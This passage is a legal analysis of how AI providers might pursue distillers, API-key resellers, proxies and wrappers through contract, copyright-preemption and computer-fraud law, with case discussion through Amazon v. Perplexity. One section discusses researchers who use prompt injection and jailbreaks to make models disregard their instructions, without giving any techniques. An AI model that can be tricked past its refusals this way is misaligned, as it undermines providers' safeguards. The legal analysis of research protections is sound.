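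Chen found that hiQ had broken the agreement both by scraping and by using the turkers, according to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. The law firm ZwillGen reports that he held hiQ liable over the turkers' fake profiles. Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) reports that he left two defenses to the scraping claim for trial. These were waiver, the argument that LinkedIn had knowingly given up its right to object, and estoppel, the argument that hiQ had reasonably relied on LinkedIn's tolerance.

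hiQ could point to LinkedIn's past conduct. Between 2015 and 2017, LinkedIn employees attended hiQ's conferences, spoke at them and accepted awards there. LinkedIn sent its cease-and-desist letter in May 2017, when it was developing a similar product. About a month earlier, one of its marketing directors had described herself in an email as "a big fan of making my job easier by knocking out the competition."

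hiQ's defenses never reached a jury because the parties settled in December 2022, after hiQ had gone out of business. The court entered an agreed judgment of $500,000, permanently barred hiQ from scraping LinkedIn or using fake accounts there, and required it to delete its scraping code and the profile data. Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, points out that the judgment's conclusions are not precedent because the parties agreed to them rather than the court finding them. The $500,000 is also a poor guide to what a breach is worth, since hiQ no longer had a business.

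AI providers face the same defenses. Staff may watch a proxy network for months to map its accounts, or a sales team may pursue a deal with a wrapper that the enforcement team wants to shut down. Either could let the defendant argue that the provider had accepted the arrangement. A prompt written objection and a record of why the provider waited would help. Fake accounts weaken these arguments, because it is hard to argue that a provider tolerated a customer whose identity it did not know.

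### How copyright law can displace a contract

Contract law is state law, and a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law claims that meet two conditions. The claim must concern the kind of material that copyright covers, such as text or images, and the right it asserts must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include copying, adapting and distributing a work. Plaintiffs usually try to show that their claim requires proof of an "extra element" that an infringement claim does not, and many courts have accepted the defendant's promise as one.

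The leading case for that view is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), from the Seventh Circuit. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings and sold them to consumers on disc at a low price, under a license that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. The court assumed that the listings were not original enough for copyright but still enforced the license. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds everyone, while a contract generally binds only the people who make it, so the license would not have bound someone who found the disc in the street.

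The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius licenses the song lyrics on its website from their owners, and its terms forbade commercial copying. It alleged that Google's search results displayed lyrics copied from its site, citing as evidence a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes it had hidden in the text. The court held the contract claim preempted because the promise not to copy gave Genius, which did not own the lyrics, essentially the same rights as a copyright owner. The order was unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

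Ninth Circuit judges have often rejected this defense when the claim is for breach of contract. Alsup took a different route in the X case, known as conflict preemption. A state-law claim can fall even if it passes the section 301(a) test, when enforcing it would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, yet X's terms forbade others to scrape or sell those posts without its consent. Alsup found three conflicts with copyright law:

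- X could stop people from copying posts whose authors were happy to have them copied.
- It could block fair use, the freedom to use copyrighted work without permission in certain circumstances.
- It could lock up user names, likes and other facts that Congress had left free for anyone to take.

The judge noted that X left ownership of posts with its users because, if it owned them, it could lose legal protection against liability for what users write. He also limited his reasoning to "a massive regime of adhesive terms," which he distinguished from contracts that two sophisticated businesses negotiate at arm's length.

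Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) called the decision arguably a significant departure from years of rulings based on the extra element. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomed its focus on whether the terms undercut copyright policy. The decision does not bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit may never review it. According to Eslinger's *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (2025), Alsup let Bright Data pursue antitrust claims against X in April 2025, then paused the case in June after the parties reported a settlement in principle.

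The most recent dispute over preemption is Reddit's suit against Anthropic. Reddit sued in a California court in June 2025 over the scraping of users' posts to train Claude, alleging breach of contract, interference with contract, trespass and two other state-law claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were in substance copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed, writing in a tentative ruling that none of them "seeks to vindicate rights equivalent to those protected by copyright," according to MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026). She sent the case back to state court on March 30, 2026.

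Anthropic then raised preemption again as a defense in state court, where the two sides argued it for nearly two hours on August 12 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). The defense is awkward for a company that may need to enforce its own terms against distillers, whose lawyers will quote its briefs. If the defense succeeds, distillers could also argue that Anthropic may not take the opposite position in a later case. Anthropic could answer that Reddit's pages are largely open to the public, while Claude is not.

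### Account rules and output rules

The provider's best general argument is that X had made its data public, as Alsup stressed, whereas a model writes each answer for one account holder, on the provider's machines and at the provider's expense. But on ownership, the provider is in a weaker position than X, which at least held a license to its users' posts. Anthropic and OpenAI assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer, and they may have none. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that an AI system cannot be an author, and that copyright protects a model's output only where a human contributed enough of it. The DC Circuit also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

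Copyright law may preempt a provider's claims over text even when that text has no copyright protection. In his November 2024 order, Alsup rejected X's argument that follower lists fell outside preemption because they weren't copyrightable. He relied on Ninth Circuit decisions holding that the Copyright Act preempts claims over a wider range of material than it protects.

If a laboratory opened a Claude account, accepted the terms and trained a rival model on the answers, its lawyers could adapt each of Alsup's three points to challenge the clause that forbids such training. They could argue that the clause stops customers from freely using answers in which they hold any copyright, rules out training that might be fair use, and restrains the use of text that nobody owns. Anthropic would rely on *ProCD*, where the court enforced a limit on the use of uncopyrightable listings against a man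 who had agreed to it. It could add that its clause forbids only one use and leaves customers free to publish and sell what Claude writes.

In the Ninth Circuit, the express preemption defense would probably fail, but conflict preemption is a serious risk for terms that millions of people accept with a click. A negotiated agreement with a large business would be safer. The provider's reasons may matter too. Alsup would have been more receptive to a claim that protected users' privacy, because privacy is not copyright's concern. When X argued in its amended complaint that it kept data away from bad actors, he replied that the lawsuit was not aimed at that problem and that X would allow the copying "so long as it gets paid." An AI provider that cited safety could expect a similar answer, because the clause bans training competing models however safe they are, and some providers sell tools for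 distilling their own models.

A ban on sharing credentials avoids most of this because it controls who may log in to a computer, which is not an exclusive right under copyright. A subscriber who rents out a login breaks the rule even if the renter copies nothing. Alsup treated claims over access separately from claims over copying. He dismissed X's access claims in May 2024 because X had not alleged any real damage from the access, and he revived them that November after X supplied details. X now alleged that scrapers, with Bright Data a substantial source, forced it to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity at a cost of over $100 million a year. It also claimed the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for official access. Bright Data objected that those fees were really for copying data. Alsup answered that there would have been no copying without access, but he warned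 that the evidence might not support the theory.

A model provider can allege this kind of damage more easily than X could, since every request uses computing power and has a published price. But the price of access may be far less than the value of the capability a distiller gained from the answers. A provider that wants compensation for the rival model, or an order against it, will probably also need the clause on outputs. It should plead the two as separate breaches, so that the claim about accounts can survive if a judge strikes the claim about outputs.

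Rules against false account details and access from closed regions also concern entry to the service and carry the same low risk. A usage policy does restrict what people do with answers, but a rule against writing malware, for example, serves a purpose unrelated to copyright. When a subscriber uses a forbidden coding tool, damage is the harder element to prove, because the provider has to show that the tool caused it a loss beyond the usage the subscriber had already bought.

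### The dispute over no-competing-model clauses

Even if copyright law does not block these clauses, many people think courts should not enforce them. One complaint is that the clauses are hypocritical, because AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often scraped from the web, and now forbid others to learn from what the models write. AI companies also appear to distill each other's models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged at the 2026 trial of his suit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

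A provider's own scraping gives a proxy operator only a weak defense to a contract claim. California courts can turn away a plaintiff with "unclean hands," but the misconduct has to relate directly to the dispute, and scraping Reddit has little to do with the operator's broken promise. Industry custom doesn't cancel an express term either, though it can help a court interpret an unclear one. If a provider knew that its American rivals were distilling its models and sued only a Chinese laboratory, the defendant could try the waiver argument that hiQ used.

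The objection about competition has more legal force. A provider that is allowed to forbid its customers to build rivals can use its contracts to protect its market position. Chen noted in the Meta case that reading the survival clause as a perpetual ban would raise serious questions under the rules on restraint of trade, which test whether a restriction is wider than a legitimate interest requires. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids many agreements not to compete. But in *Ixchel*, which also narrowed interference claims, the California Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses are not automatically void, and judges weigh their harm to competition against their benefits.

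Suing can also prompt an antitrust counterclaim. Alsup let Bright Data's proceed because it plausibly alleged a monopolistic scheme built on exclusionary agreements, according to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025). One term barred X's data customers from buying from any business that scraped the site. Bright Data also alleged that X was using its data practices to favor xAI, as Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reported. An AI provider sells access and competes with some of its customers, so it should expect a similar allegation.

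Providers can reply that competitors remain free to build models, and that the clause only stops them from using the provider's product to do it. A company that spends heavily on a model and sells answers cheaply has the same reason as ProCD to limit what buyers do with them. Without a limit, it might raise prices or sell to fewer people. Providers can also make a safety argument, since a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards and its maker is not bound by any usage policy.

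Sokhansanj accepts that mass distillation often breaks providers' terms, but he opposes giving providers anything like a property right in outputs because he thinks it would concentrate power in a few companies. He wants providers and the government to pursue the fake accounts and proxies instead. He also doubts that distillation contributes much to dangerous capabilities, and cites DeepSeek, which built some of China's strongest models although Anthropic's February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. That example is weaker now because Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was about 80 times as high, though a count of exchanges does not show how much the model improved.

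The clause's wording will affect how well it withstands these objections. A ban on training a competing model with the service's answers is fairly easy to justify as protection against copying. Anthropic's ban on building any competing product is broader, and could cover a rival that only used Claude to fix bugs in its code. A court that weighs the restraint against its purpose is less likely to enforce the broader ban.

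## What counts as access without authorization

The CFAA lets a provider sue intruders who never accepted its terms, such as a thief with a stolen key. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how companies turned this anti-hacking law into a favorite claim in business and workplace disputes. Judges have since limited the law's reach, mainly by narrowing the meaning of "authorization," which Congress never defined. A provider's chances now depend on how the proxy got in and whether the provider had told the proxy's operator to stay out.

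### The provisions a provider would use

Four of the offenses that the U.S. Code lists in 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a) could apply to a proxy.

| Provision | What the defendant must have done | Likely use against a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and obtained information | The general claim, since a model's answers are information |
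| (a)(4) | Knowingly and with intent to defraud, gained unauthorized or excessive access, furthered the fraud and obtained something of value | Stolen keys, fraudulent payment cards, borrowed identities |
| (a)(5) | Damaged the integrity or availability of data or a system, through unauthorized access or by sending a harmful program or command | Traffic heavy enough to disrupt the service for other customers |
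| (a)(6) | Knowingly and with intent to defraud, trafficked in passwords or similar information that allows unauthorized access | Merchants who sell stolen keys |

The servers that run a model easily qualify as "protected computers," which include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States. A person exceeds authorized access by accessing a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter."

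Subsection (a)(4) does not apply if the defendant sought and obtained only the use of a computer, and that use was worth $5,000 or less in a year. The thieves behind the architect's $25,000 bill would exceed that limit, but a hobbyist who found one leaked key might not. A distiller would have trouble relying on the exception because it wants the model's answers as well as computer time.

The trafficking offense suits the divided market that Qian described because it covers a merchant who sells a key without ever using it. Trafficking means transferring a credential to someone else, or getting control of it in order to transfer it. The offense fits a proxy operator less well, because his customers receive only a credential he issued and he may never transfer the provider's key. The provider could argue that the operator's credential is also "similar information" because it gives access to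 the model, but that stretches the phrase.

Under subsection (g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue for compensatory damages and an injunction. The case must involve one of five kinds of harm, which for a provider will nearly always be a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. A plaintiff who relies on that kind can recover only economic damages. The plaintiff must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so a company that monitors a proxy network for a long time before suing may lose part of its claim.

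The same definitions govern criminal cases. Violating (a)(2) can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, as nearly every proxy operator does. A broad reading of "authorization" in a civil suit therefore also expands criminal liability. Courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, a principle called the rule of lenity, and they apply it to the CFAA even in civil cases.

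### Whose permission counts

David Nosal, a regional director at the executive search firm Korn/Ferry, secretly set up a competitor with several colleagues. While they still worked at the firm, some of them used their own passwords to download lists from Searcher, its confidential database of more than a million executives. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit threw out the charges over those downloads. The colleagues had permission to use the database, and the court held that breaking an employer's rules about its use does not violate the CFAA.

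Other charges concerned three logins by former employees after Korn/Ferry had canceled the group's passwords. The former employees used a password lent to them by Nosal's old assistant, who still worked at the firm. The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), often called *Nosal II*. Judge McKeown wrote that authorization simply means permission, that only Korn/Ferry could give it, and that the assistant had no power to override her employer.

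Judge Reinhardt, dissenting, thought that either the system's owner or a legitimate account holder could give permission. He gave the example of a person who logs in to a spouse's bank account to pay a bill, against the bank's rules. He also argued that nobody would convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in over the homeowner's objection. McKeown answered that the case was about people whose access the firm had expressly revoked, and that (a)(4) requires an intent to defraud, so families who share passwords were not at risk. But as Reinhardt pointed out, (a)(2) also uses the phrase "without authorization" and doesn't require that intent, and courts give the phrase one meaning throughout the statute.

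The same court first issued its decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* a week after *Nosal II*. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008, with its members' consent, it began using their Facebook accounts to invite their friends to join. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address. Power switched addresses and continued into January.

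In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016, amended opinion), the Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably have thought its members' consent was enough until Facebook's letter arrived, much as if a friend had let it use a computer. After that, Power also needed Facebook's permission. Judge Graber compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has banned him, he can't go back in on his friend's permission alone.

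In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit drew two rules from the earlier cases. Using a computer can violate the CFAA if the user never had permission or the owner has explicitly revoked it, and breaking a website's terms of use is not enough without something more. Power also lost under California Penal Code section 502, which a California provider would normally plead alongside the CFAA. Section 502 may reach somewhat further, because it requires only that the defendant knowingly accessed a computer and took or used data without permission.

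### Gates that are up or down

The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He was allowed to use the database for police work, but department policy forbade any other use. The government argued that he exceeded his authorized access by searching for a forbidden purpose. The Congressional Research Service explains that this theory would have made criminal liability depend on terms of service and other private policies.

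Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, rejected the government's reading. She held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from a part of the computer that is closed to him, such as a file or database, but not by misusing information that is open to him. She noted warnings that the government's reading would criminalize embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook. SCOTUSblog quotes her test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," under which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it.

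Barrett did not settle what can serve as a gate. In footnote 8 she left open whether only technological limits count or whether courts should also look to "limits contained in contracts or policies." In footnote 9 she suggested that the test may be authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials get him past the gate. A Lawfare contributor had hoped for a clearer answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called footnote 8 odd because most of the opinion seemed to require a defendant to defeat a technical barrier.

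Footnote 8 matters to model providers because some of their contract terms look like gates. A ban on training competing models restricts the purpose of use, which *Van Buren* plainly excludes as a basis for CFAA liability. A ban on access from China, or on sharing a login, restricts who may enter at all. If contracts can close gates, breaking either of these access rules might support a CFAA claim against someone who has never received a ban notice. But they are also the kind of private rule that alarmed the Court, and the rule of lenity favors the narrower reading of the statute.

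Later courts have mostly avoided the question. In August 2025 the Third Circuit decided *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, which involved an employee who gave a colleague her login while she was home sick. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports that the court ruled that employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking." The ruling casts serious doubt on purely contractual gates in the Third Circuit.

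In its 2022 *hiQ* decision, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a page anyone with a browser can see has no gate to raise or lower. That meant hiQ could probably keep scraping public LinkedIn profiles without violating the CFAA, even after a letter and a block like the ones Facebook used against Power. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it needed to find only serious questions in hiQ's favor.

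Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping* lists the three categories the court used: information open to everyone, information that requires authorization the user has, and information that requires authorization the user lacks. An API falls into the last two categories, while a chat page that works without an account is closer to LinkedIn's public profiles. OpenAI can block a scraper from such a page, but it may struggle to show that the scraper violated the CFAA by returning.

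The most useful recent decision for providers involved debt collectors. Guy Cuomo helped run two companies that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff created accounts on New York State's website in the debtors' names, entered their Social Security numbers and started applications for unemployment benefits, which made the state's computer display each person's latest employer. When the state blocked the office's network address, his staff used a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise their location.

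In *USA v. Cuomo* (2025), Cuomo argued that there was no gate because anybody could open an account with a name and an email address. The Second Circuit agreed that this first step was open to the public, but found a gate at the second step, where users had to enter a Social Security number and address to reach employment records. The state required these so that people could not see each other's records. Because that gate was built into the software, the court did not have to decide whether a contract could create one. It upheld his convictions.

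### Stolen keys and shared logins

Using a stolen API key is the clear case of access without authorization. McKeown wrote that a thief who used a stolen password on Searcher would "without doubt" have lacked authorization, and Reinhardt agreed that people who steal or guess passwords are hackers. Neither the provider nor the customer gave the thief permission, so it doesn't matter which of them can give it. The provider doesn't need to send a warning first, and footnote 8 is no obstacle because the provider can rely on a technological barrier. The customer whose key was stolen may also have a claim.

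The defendant's knowledge can still be an issue. An operator may say that he bought the keys in bulk and believed the seller had a right to them. At Nosal's trial, the judge told jurors they could treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, and the Ninth Circuit approved that instruction. Under it, an operator who buys hundreds of keys in other companies' names at a steep discount will have difficulty denying knowledge. The programmer in Shanghai has a much better defense because she saw only the proxy's own credential, and the Third Circuit has suggested that a defendant must both intend the access and know it was unauthorized.

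When subscribers pool or rent out a paid account, the outcome depends on whose permission counts. Anthropic, as the provider, would quote McKeown to argue that it owns the computers and gives each login to one person, so a subscriber has no more power to admit strangers than Nosal's assistant had. The operator would answer that McKeown said her case "was not about password sharing," and that in *Power Ventures* the same court thought users' consent could be enough until Facebook withdrew permission. The operator has the better argument before a ban, because the only rule against sharing is then in the contract, and the Ninth Circuit requires more than a breach of terms.

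A court might still treat a reseller differently from a family that shares a password. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), which is generally skeptical of CFAA claims by model makers, acknowledges that sharing a password to avoid paying a site might violate the statute. A business that splits one subscription among many customers seems to be doing much the same thing. But an intent to avoid paying is relevant to the fraud element of (a)(4), and the provider would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

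EFF (2025) argued in a brief supporting the defendants that using valid credentials to reach publicly available information is not unauthorized access. This argument is of limited help to a proxy, because a model's answers are not public the way a LinkedIn profile is.

Unauthorized access is even harder for a provider to establish when a company shares its accounts with its parent. If Ant's Singapore company held real accounts and let its parent's staff use them, Anthropic had given the account holder access, and only its ownership rule prohibited the arrangement. *Durenleau* would not settle the question, because the borrower in that case was an employee who had her own access, while Anthropic had given Ant's employees in China none. Still, a provider would be wise to revoke the parent company's permission expressly before relying on the CFAA.

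### Whether open registration is a gate

Accounts opened with false details matter most for distillation, because Anthropic's complaints describe thousands of them. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Maldonado says that CFAA violations are "likely present" in campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls. Sokhansanj also considers the CFAA one of the more promising tools and cites *Cuomo*, but he says only that false accounts and proxies "could implicate" the statute.

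The provider can first argue that when it compares a passport with a live selfie, it is asking for proof that the user is someone it has chosen to admit, as New York did with Social Security numbers. A user who submits somebody else's passport gets in with that person's credentials. The Third Circuit has cited *Cuomo* and an earlier Fifth Circuit case as examples of defendants who broke the law by misrepresenting themselves as authorized users. Anthropic could add that a laboratory that hides its Chinese ownership obtains permission meant for someone else.

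The defense would respond that in *Cuomo*, opening an account with a name and an email address did not itself break the law, even though the names were false. It would add that New York's access controls protected records about other people, whereas a model generates a new answer for each user. A sign-up form that accepts any name lets in honest and dishonest people alike, so giving a false name is closer to using a pseudonym on Facebook, as in *Van Buren*, than to bypassing an access control.

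Trespass law, which courts often borrow from in these cases, gives the defense some support. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), the Seventh Circuit held that people who posed as patients to investigate an eye clinic had not trespassed, because the clinic was open to anybody who asked for its services. A provider can reply that it does not sell to everybody, but this is persuasive only if its software actually turns people away.

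A court would probably look at what the provider checked. Typing a false name into a form is unlikely to make access unauthorized. Using another person's documents to pass an identity check closely resembles the conduct in *Cuomo*, particularly where the check protects one part of the service. A customer who uses somebody else's verified organization to reach a model that OpenAI restricts has entered an area closed to him, which fits *Van Buren*'s definition of exceeding authorized access well.

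A false location is weaker evidence of unauthorized access than a false identity. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that bypassing an IP address block is not, by itself, unauthorized use, because a blocked person may not know why the connection failed. Cuomo's staff also hid their IP address, but the Second Circuit based its decision on the identity check. A laboratory that bypasses only a country filter would have a reasonable defense until Anthropic tells it directly that it may not use Claude.

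### Wrappers and tools that break the rules

*Van Buren* usually defeats a claim against a licensed wrapper that ignores the usage policy, because the provider issued the key that gives the developer access. A developer who lets its math chatbot answer any question is using that access in a way the provider forbade, as the sergeant did. The same reasoning protects a customer who opened an account honestly and then trained a competing model on the answers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* states that misusing a service to which a person has lawful access does not violate the CFAA.

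The provider has a claim for unauthorized access if the wrapper reaches something its key was not meant to give access to, such as another customer's stored files or a restricted model. Otherwise the provider has to rely on the contract or withdraw the wrapper's permission.

A subscriber who uses a forbidden coding tool is in a similar position, since Anthropic gave that subscriber a login and objects only to the program. The toolmaker may be more exposed to liability, especially if its own servers send the requests after it has received a warning. Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent raises a version of this question. Anthropic's technical block of third-party tools in January 2026 does not by itself mean that every subscriber who got around it accessed Claude without authorization, because the subscribers still had permission to use Claude.

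### How to make a ban provable

Revoking an operator's access can make a weak claim strong. The provider then has to prove that it told the operator to stay out, that the operator knew permission had ended, and that the operator came back. It no longer has to argue about footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, who may lend a login, or whether a sign-up form counts as a gate.

Permission to access a system can last until the party that granted it withdraws it. Jude Denis worked for a few days for the Prostate Cancer Foundation, which gave her a link to a board member's email. She turned down the job, used the link a month later to copy documents, and passed them to a friend, Frances Eddings, who threatened to release them unless the foundation paid. The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025) vacated Eddings's conviction, over a dissent, because Denis's resignation had not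 ended her permission. Only the foundation could withdraw it, and it did not do so until it disabled the link.

The court also rejected Eddings's argument that an owner must lock a person out to revoke permission, writing that revocation "might take nothing more than an email." The decision does not fit perfectly with *Durenleau*, which the same court decided less than four months earlier and which required code-based hacking. One way to reconcile the two decisions is to distinguish a rule about how to use a computer from a direct statement that someone may not use it at all.

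Some clauses end permission automatically when a customer breaks the terms. The Third Circuit left open whether a contract can automatically end an employee's permission on resignation, and the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide what happens when "an automatic boilerplate revocation" follows a breach. If such clauses worked, a provider could turn any breach into unauthorized access by adding a sentence to its contract, which would undo the rule that a breach alone is not enough. The same problem affects the standard messages that providers send when they close accounts by the million. A person who reads "your account has been disabled" may think that only that account is affected and open another in good faith.

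A provider that expects to sue should therefore pick its main targets and take these steps for each of them.

1. Identify the operator and save the evidence. Payment details, network addresses and test purchases can connect the accounts, and the records should be safe before anybody closes an account and alerts the operator.
2. Send a notice to that person or company by name. It should state that all permission to access the provider's computers has ended, through any account, including accounts that belong to other people. Facebook's letter worked because it did more than list broken terms. It told Power that it might have broken the law and could no longer use the site.
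3. Get proof that the notice arrived. If the operator is known only by a Telegram name, the provider should send it there and to every email address on the accounts. A reply, or a message telling customers about the ban, is better evidence than a delivery receipt.
4. Disable the accounts and keys, and block the addresses. The block confirms the notice and gives the operator a technical barrier to get around, although a block without a notice may prove little.
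5. Record every return. For each new account, the provider needs the date, the traffic and the evidence that ties it to the person who received the notice.
6. Separate the traffic before and after the notice. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit vacated the damages award and told the trial judge to count only what happened after the letter.

Facebook had unusually good evidence in *Power Ventures*. Power admitted taking data after Facebook forbade it, and its chief executive had written in an email that the company should prepare for Facebook to try to block it. Proxy operators are unlikely to make such admissions, so a provider may have to use patterns in its records to prove that a new account belongs to the same person as a closed one. Qian reports that suppliers replace closed accounts within hours, so the provider would have to do this often.

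If the operator rents logins from subscribers after receiving a ban notice, their consent does not protect him, just as the assistant's password did not protect Nosal's colleagues. If he opens new accounts under invented names, the provider can argue both that he lied to get access and that he already knew he was banned. The operator's customers and the merchant who sold him the accounts have not received a notice, so the provider would need a separate basis for suing them.

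A person who runs a wrapper or proxy through a company does not necessarily escape personal liability. The Ninth Circuit held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because the campaign was his idea and he directed it, and a jury convicted Nosal even though other people logged in. Both cases would help a provider whose named defendant is a shell company with no assets.

### The risk to researchers and ordinary users

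A broad reading of the CFAA would also reach safety researchers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, often against the provider's rules and sometimes through accounts not in their real names. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examine whether prompt injection, which uses carefully written text to make a model disregard its instructions, can violate the statute. They begin with a proposal by 23 AI experts to protect researchers who evaluate models in good faith. The experts were concerned partly because it was unclear how laws like the CFAA apply to services such as ChatGPT.

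The difficult question is whether a model's refusal counts as a technical barrier. A provider could argue that it trained the model to refuse certain requests, so a user who tricks the model into answering has broken through a barrier, and some legal scholars accept this argument. But that user is still using the part of the system the provider opened to them, and because a model may refuse a question one minute and answer it the next, its refusals are poor notice of what is off limits. The provider would have a stronger case if the trick exposed another customer's data, which the user was never allowed to access.

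*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the CFAA has no exception for research. The paper reports that *Van Buren* eased the risk and that work done with valid credentials issued to the researcher should be safe, but it calls the statute's application to attacks on AI an open question. The Justice Department announced in May 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and even a weak legal threat may lead a researcher to abandon a project before a court can rule on it.

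Another objection concerns competition. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written before *Van Buren*, argued that the CFAA should not become "a sweeping anti-competition statute," and that companies already had other legal remedies for broken terms. If a provider could treat its ban on competing models as a limit on access, for example, it would have a federal claim against a rival that had only distilled a model from answers it had paid for. The rival could also face criminal penalties.

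Providers can answer most objections to broad CFAA claims by limiting them to people who got past a real barrier with a credential or identity that was not theirs, and people who returned after individual notice of a ban. Those limits would exclude a researcher who jailbreaks a model through her own account, a couple who share a password, and a subscriber who prefers another coding tool. They would still cover stolen keys, borrowed passports and operators who ignore a ban, the cases that existing decisions best support. Broader claims would also risk another narrow ruling, perhaps in a case with a sympathetic defendant.

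Even this limited approach leaves the provider with much power, because the provider alone decides whom to ban. Anthropic cut off OpenAI and Windsurf in 2025 during commercial disputes, and a formal notice to either company might have made later use by its staff a federal offense. The rule could also cover a researcher who receives a ban notice because her testing triggered the provider's filters, then opens a second account to finish her work. Her good intentions may not protect her, because (a)(2) does not require a bad purpose. Providers could reduce that risk by letting researchers appeal bans and by promising in their terms not to sue over good-faith testing. Neither step would weaken a case against someone reselling access.

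## Who accesses the model: the user, the tool or the intermediary

A provider can lose under the CFAA even after sending a flawless ban notice. The statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, so the provider must prove that the defendant did the accessing, which is difficult when one company's software acts for another company's customer. The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping assistant. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that the shopper probably accessed Amazon's computers and the assistant's maker did not.

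### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional feature, which the court called the Assistant, that carries out tasks on websites. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle.

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page that Amazon has sent to the browser.
2. It sends the screenshot from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
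3. Those servers analyze the picture and send back an instruction for navigating the site, for example to open a certain product page.
4. The browser follows the instruction, so the request for the next page travels from the user's computer to Amazon under the user's own login.

Perplexity's Assistant needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers to work, the court wrote in a passage reproduced in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). On the evidence before the court, the servers determined the steps, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

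Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using AI agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon also told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string (text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, accusing the company of refusing to operate transparently and demanding that it stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

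Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and its California counterpart, Penal Code section 502, which lawyers call the CDAFA.

### The injunction Amazon won and lost

Like Facebook in its case against Power Ventures, Amazon had sent a notice to a named company, which then kept using customers' accounts with their consent. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco relied on that precedent when she granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after the notice and had sent private user data to its own servers. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon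 data its agents had obtained.

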